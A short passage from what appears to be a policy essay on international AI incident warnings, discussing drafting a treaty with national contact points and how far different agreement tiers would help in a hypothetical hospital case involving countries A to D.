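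Governments could draft the treaty on warnings now, without waiting for the earlier steps in this sequence. They could draft it with the contact points as the recipients of warnings, then sign it when a serious incident or a willing leader created an opportunity.

In the hospital case, the form and the contact points would probably be enough to warn D if A's authority was willing to forward the developer's report. Saving the logs in B would require at least a two-party agreement between B and C. Even the strongest tier would not guarantee C the developer's test results, because A could still refuse on grounds of national interest.
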